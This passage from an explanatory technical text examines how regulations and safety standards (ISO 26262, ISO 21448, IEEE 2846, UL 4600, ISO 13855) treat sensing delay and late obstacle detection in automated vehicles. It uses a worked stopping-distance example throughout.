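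Countries differ in how much they add to the global text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one delegate told the forum that her country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. China takes part through the technical regulation, so any Chinese figure for range or delay has to come from its national standards. Since 2022, the EU has had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, which combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with tests. For lane keeping, EU countries use the UN range table.

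Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that spells out this standard. The Act contains no figure for sensing range or delay.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Its consultation runs from July 2026 to July 2027, and the proposed topics include safety cases, system capabilities and testing. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so there is no federal minimum for how far ahead a driverless car must detect an obstacle.

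## Sensing delay in safety-engineering standards

The newest vehicle regulations require manufacturers to argue that their vehicles detect obstacles early enough. Engineers usually base that argument on voluntary standards written by expert committees. These standards become binding only when a law or contract refers to them. They cover different causes of danger, so which standard applies depends on why the detection was late.

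In a version of the running example with one change, the stationary car comes into range at 130 m, but the software detects it only 1.5 s later, at 80 m, even though no part is broken. After the usual further delay of 0.5 s, the example car brakes at 5 m/s² and hits the stationary car at 79 km/h.

### Faults and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of this subject. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its guideline volume (ISO, 2018) expressly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) was written to fill that gap. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) where the specification is incomplete or unsuitable, or where the technology can't do what the situation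 demands.

The collision at 79 km/h is the same in every row of this table, but the standard that applies changes with the cause:

| Why the detection came 1.5 s late | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory chip failed and the program had to restart | random hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error made the software work through old frames first | systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
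| The specification demands 15 detections in a row before braking | insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |
| The detector is unsure about a dark car until it is 80 m away | performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker flooded the vehicle's network with messages | cyberattack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The boundary between the two ISO standards is less sharp than the table shows. ISO 26262 counts errors of design and specification as systematic faults, and ISO concedes in ISO 21448 that insufficiencies could be read that way too. In practice, the standards differ because under ISO 26262 the intended function is assumed to be safe and the analysis looks for deviations from it, so a detector that meets its specification has not deviated, however slow it is.

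In the crashes described earlier, Uber's one-second suppression of braking was a deliberate design choice, and so was the rule that made Ford's driver-assistance system ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. Both would probably count as insufficiencies of specification, and a search for broken parts would have missed them.

### How long a fault may last

ISO 26262 limits how long a vehicle may take to detect a fault and react to it. The limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The SAE paper *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that the standard calls for identifying this interval and dividing it up, but gives very little guidance on how.

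Suppose the example car's lidar freezes just as the stationary car comes into range, and keeps sending its last picture of an empty road. The hazardous event could be taken to begin after 0.57 s, when the car can no longer stop in time by braking at 5 m/s²; after 2.05 s, when it can no longer do so at 9 m/s²; or after 3.9 s, when it hits the stationary car. The choice changes the limit by a factor of almost seven. Another SAE paper, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), confirms that engineers can record the moment of the fault exactly but settle the start of the hazardous event by subjective judgement.

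If a monitoring program needs 0.3 s to detect the frozen lidar, the strictest reading leaves 0.27 s for the vehicle to react and for the brakes to take hold. Because the lidar no longer shows the road, the vehicle would also have to rely on another sensor or brake without knowing whether anything was there. Braking hard at every brief lidar fault would bring back phantom braking, so engineers have a reason to prefer a later end point.

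None of this helps with the working detector that is 1.5 s late, because the interval starts with a fault and this detector has none. A monitoring program that checks whether the lidar sends fresh data and whether every program finishes on time would detect no problem.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

The standard's examples of a performance insufficiency are limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation. These correspond to the delay, the detection distance and the deceleration in the stopping-distance formula.

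An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In the late-detection case, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness with dark cars at long range, and the triggering condition might be an unlit black car on an unlit road. The same scheme covers false alarms, such as the standard's example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

Engineers who find such a combination can improve the detector or restrict the function. If the detector finds dark cars reliably only from 80 m at night, a speed limit of 93 km/h after dark would let the car stop within that distance, assuming a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s². UN Regulation 157 requires the same kind of adaptation by law. The standard then calls for evaluating the known scenarios, searching for unknown ones, and monitoring the vehicle once customers are driving it.

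The acceptance criterion sets how much risk may remain, and the standard suggests a form such as one accident per X km. A validation target is the test result that supports this criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in Y hours of driving. The developer chooses X and Y. Graubohm and colleagues note that the necessary public debate has not yet led to general agreement on acceptance criteria for automated driving, and call for a broader discussion.

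These criteria can be demanding once the blanks are filled in. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the car meets a stopped car in its lane once in 100,000 km, and that the criterion allows one collision with a stopped car in 10 million km. Detection may then come too late in at most one encounter in 100. To show this with 95 percent confidence by driving alone, the developer would need about 30 million km without such a collision. Staging 300 encounters on a test track is far cheaper, but the result depends on whether the staged cars are as hard to detect as real ones.

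### A worked example with a stationary object

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies these steps to a simple function. A test robot called SPIDER drives itself along a one-way road towards a stationary object. It has a 16-beam lidar at each corner and brakes when an object comes closer than a minimum distance.

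The RSS formula gives the robot's stopping distance when the object's speed is set to zero. The robot travels at 50 km/h, takes 1 s to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 13.9 m at its initial speed, up to 1.0 m more by accelerating, and 25.2 m while braking, for a total of up to 40.1 m.

They then assume that this distance always lies within the range of the sensors. But an object within range may still be detected late. A robot whose lidars reach 41 m satisfies the assumption, yet if detection takes 1.5 s longer than the one second allowed, the robot travels another 20.8 m before braking and hits the object at about 41 km/h. To stop in time, it would need the object in range from 61 m. A common type of 16-beam lidar has 2° between neighbouring beams, which puts them 1.4 m apart at 40 m, so a car might reflect only one row of points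 at the distance where the robot has to brake.

The assumption describes the normal case, and the next step is to look for conditions that break it. Three of those they analyse are:

| Triggering condition | Effect | Hazard | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility under 500 m | lidar range may fall below the distance to the object | collision | add radar |
| Heavy fog, visibility under 200 m | fog particles may look like objects | needless emergency braking | better algorithms and more kinds of sensor |
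| Heavy rain, over 7.6 mm an hour | braking distance grows on the wet road | collision | detect the rain and assume weaker braking |

All three conditions are weather conditions. A detector that is slow in clear, dry conditions would need its own row, which an engineer would have to think to add. The method also adds one condition at a time to make causes easier to identify, but heavy rain can lengthen the braking distance and shorten lidar range at once. If the robot could brake at only 2.5 m/s² in the rain, it would need 65 m to stop, and its lidar range would be shorter than in dry weather.

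Expósito Jiménez and colleagues leave the last step, quantifying the remaining risk, to later work. They explain that the probability of each triggering condition is hard to find and differs between countries. Their example is therefore a good guide to the procedure, but it can't show whether a given delay is acceptable.

### Assumptions about other road users

IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions behind safety models such as RSS. It lists what a developer must assume about other road users in common situations, such as how hard they may brake, how fast they may move and how long they may take to respond. According to the working group's overview (IEEE, 2022), this response time is that of the other road users. The list does not include the automated vehicle's own sensing delay.

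When an automated vehicle follows another, the only assumption the standard lists is the hardest braking of the vehicle in front. A stationary car will not brake, so the standard adds nothing about when the example car should have detected it. The standard becomes relevant once detection is late, because the car may then have to brake hard in front of other traffic. From 80 m, with a delay of 0.5 s, the example car can still stop with 1.6 m to spare if it brakes at 9 m/s². Whether it may brake that hard depends on the driver behind, and the standard does require assumptions about a following vehicle's response time and braking.

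The standard sets no values. The overview found only two such figures in existing regulations, the UN's 5 m/s² threshold for an emergency manoeuvre and a German rule that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the earlier RSS example at 120 km/h, the German figure would raise the minimum gap from 65 to 79 m. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose and check values. IEEE warns on its working-group page that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment to the main standard.

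The overview goes too far, at least for this case, in presenting IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. A developer could be cautious in every assumption the standard lists and still sell a vehicle that detects stationary cars 1.5 s late.

### The safety case

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole autonomous vehicle and requires a safety case. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe it as a checklist of the elements a safety case needs. The standard doesn't prescribe a maximum sensing delay or a minimum detection range.

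A safety case is useful here because it puts assumptions from different teams side by side. Suppose the perception team's tests show that its detector finds 99 percent of stationary cars by 80 m, and the braking team's tests show that the vehicle stops from 120 km/h for every car detected by 130 m. Both results are correct, but a vehicle travelling at 120 km/h that first detects a stationary car at 80 m hits it at 79 km/h. To argue that the vehicle stops in time, the safety case has to connect the two distances, which lets an assessor find the 50 m gap.

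This works only if the claims are specific enough to conflict. If the perception team had claimed "reliable detection of relevant obstacles" and the braking team had assumed the same, the claim and the assumption would match and the 50 m discrepancy would stay hidden.

### New editions

Both ISO standards are under revision. Work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *ISO/AWI 21448*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition of ISO 26262 would not appear before 2027. The volume that defines the fault-tolerant time interval was still a working draft in March 2026, according to *ISO/WD 26262-1.2* from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

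According to the Chinese version of UL Solutions' article, the new edition of ISO 26262 has to fit with two recent documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles and ISO/TS 5083 on the design and testing of automated driving systems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTS 5083* listed ISO/TS 5083 at the publication stage in early 2025. ISO/TS 5083 covers trucks and buses as well as cars, but it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out, so it will take years to apply to much of the traffic.

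### The contrast with machine safety

Factories have a standard that turns sensor delay directly into a distance. ISO 13855, whose current edition is from ISO (2024), specifies how far from a dangerous machine a light curtain or laser scanner must detect an approaching person. The formula is:

S = K × T + D + Z

- S is the required distance between the edge of the detection zone and the danger.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking.
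- T is the total response time, from the sensor's reaction until the machine is safe.
- D is how far a person can reach past the edge before the sensor reacts.
- Z is a supplement for measurement errors and similar effects.

*3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, gives an example with an industrial robot. With a response time of 0.3 s, K × T is 480 mm. The sensor detects an arm only from the elbow upwards, so a forearm and outstretched hand can reach 388 mm past the zone's edge undetected. Supplements add 105 mm, so the zone has to begin 973 mm from the robot's reach. If the sensor took 1.5 s longer, whether because of a fault or an insufficiency, the distance would grow by 2.4 m to 3.37 m.

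The standard is also stricter about delay than most published figures for automated vehicles. It defines a sensor's response time as a maximum. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, engineers who measure T use the highest of ten results, not the average.

The 2024 edition even has a version for moving machines. Pilz gives an extra term for the distance the machine itself covers:

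S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_r²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed, d its deceleration, a its possible acceleration and t_r the response time of the safety system. The example car responds in 0.5 s and brakes for 6.67 s. With t_m as the braking time and a as zero, T is 7.17 s and S_M is 238.9 m minus 111.1 m, or 127.8 m, the same as the stopping distance in the running example. Another 1.5 s of delay increases S_M to 177.8 m.

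So the arithmetic works on the road too, but the guarantee about the sensor does not carry over. ISO 13855 defines the detection zone as the area in which the sensor detects a specified test piece, and manufacturers certify sensors against such pieces. The largest piece for whole-body detection is 200 mm across. The standard covers only people aged 14 or older and excludes running, jumping and falling. The sensor also usually stays in the same place, under the same lights, for years.

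No test piece represents everything that can lie on a motorway, from a black car to a tyre, in every kind of weather. A factory can move the edge of the detection zone outwards by 2.4 m by giving up some floor space, but a car can't extend its lidar's range by 50 m, so it has to slow down. An unnecessary stop by a robot delays production, but a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

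Even in factories, false alarms weaken the protection. DGUV warns that unwanted stops give workers an incentive to bypass the sensor.

The method transfers best to slow driverless vehicles on closed sites. At 2 m/s (7 km/h), an extra 1.5 s of delay adds 3 m to the stopping distance, which a certified scanner can often cover.
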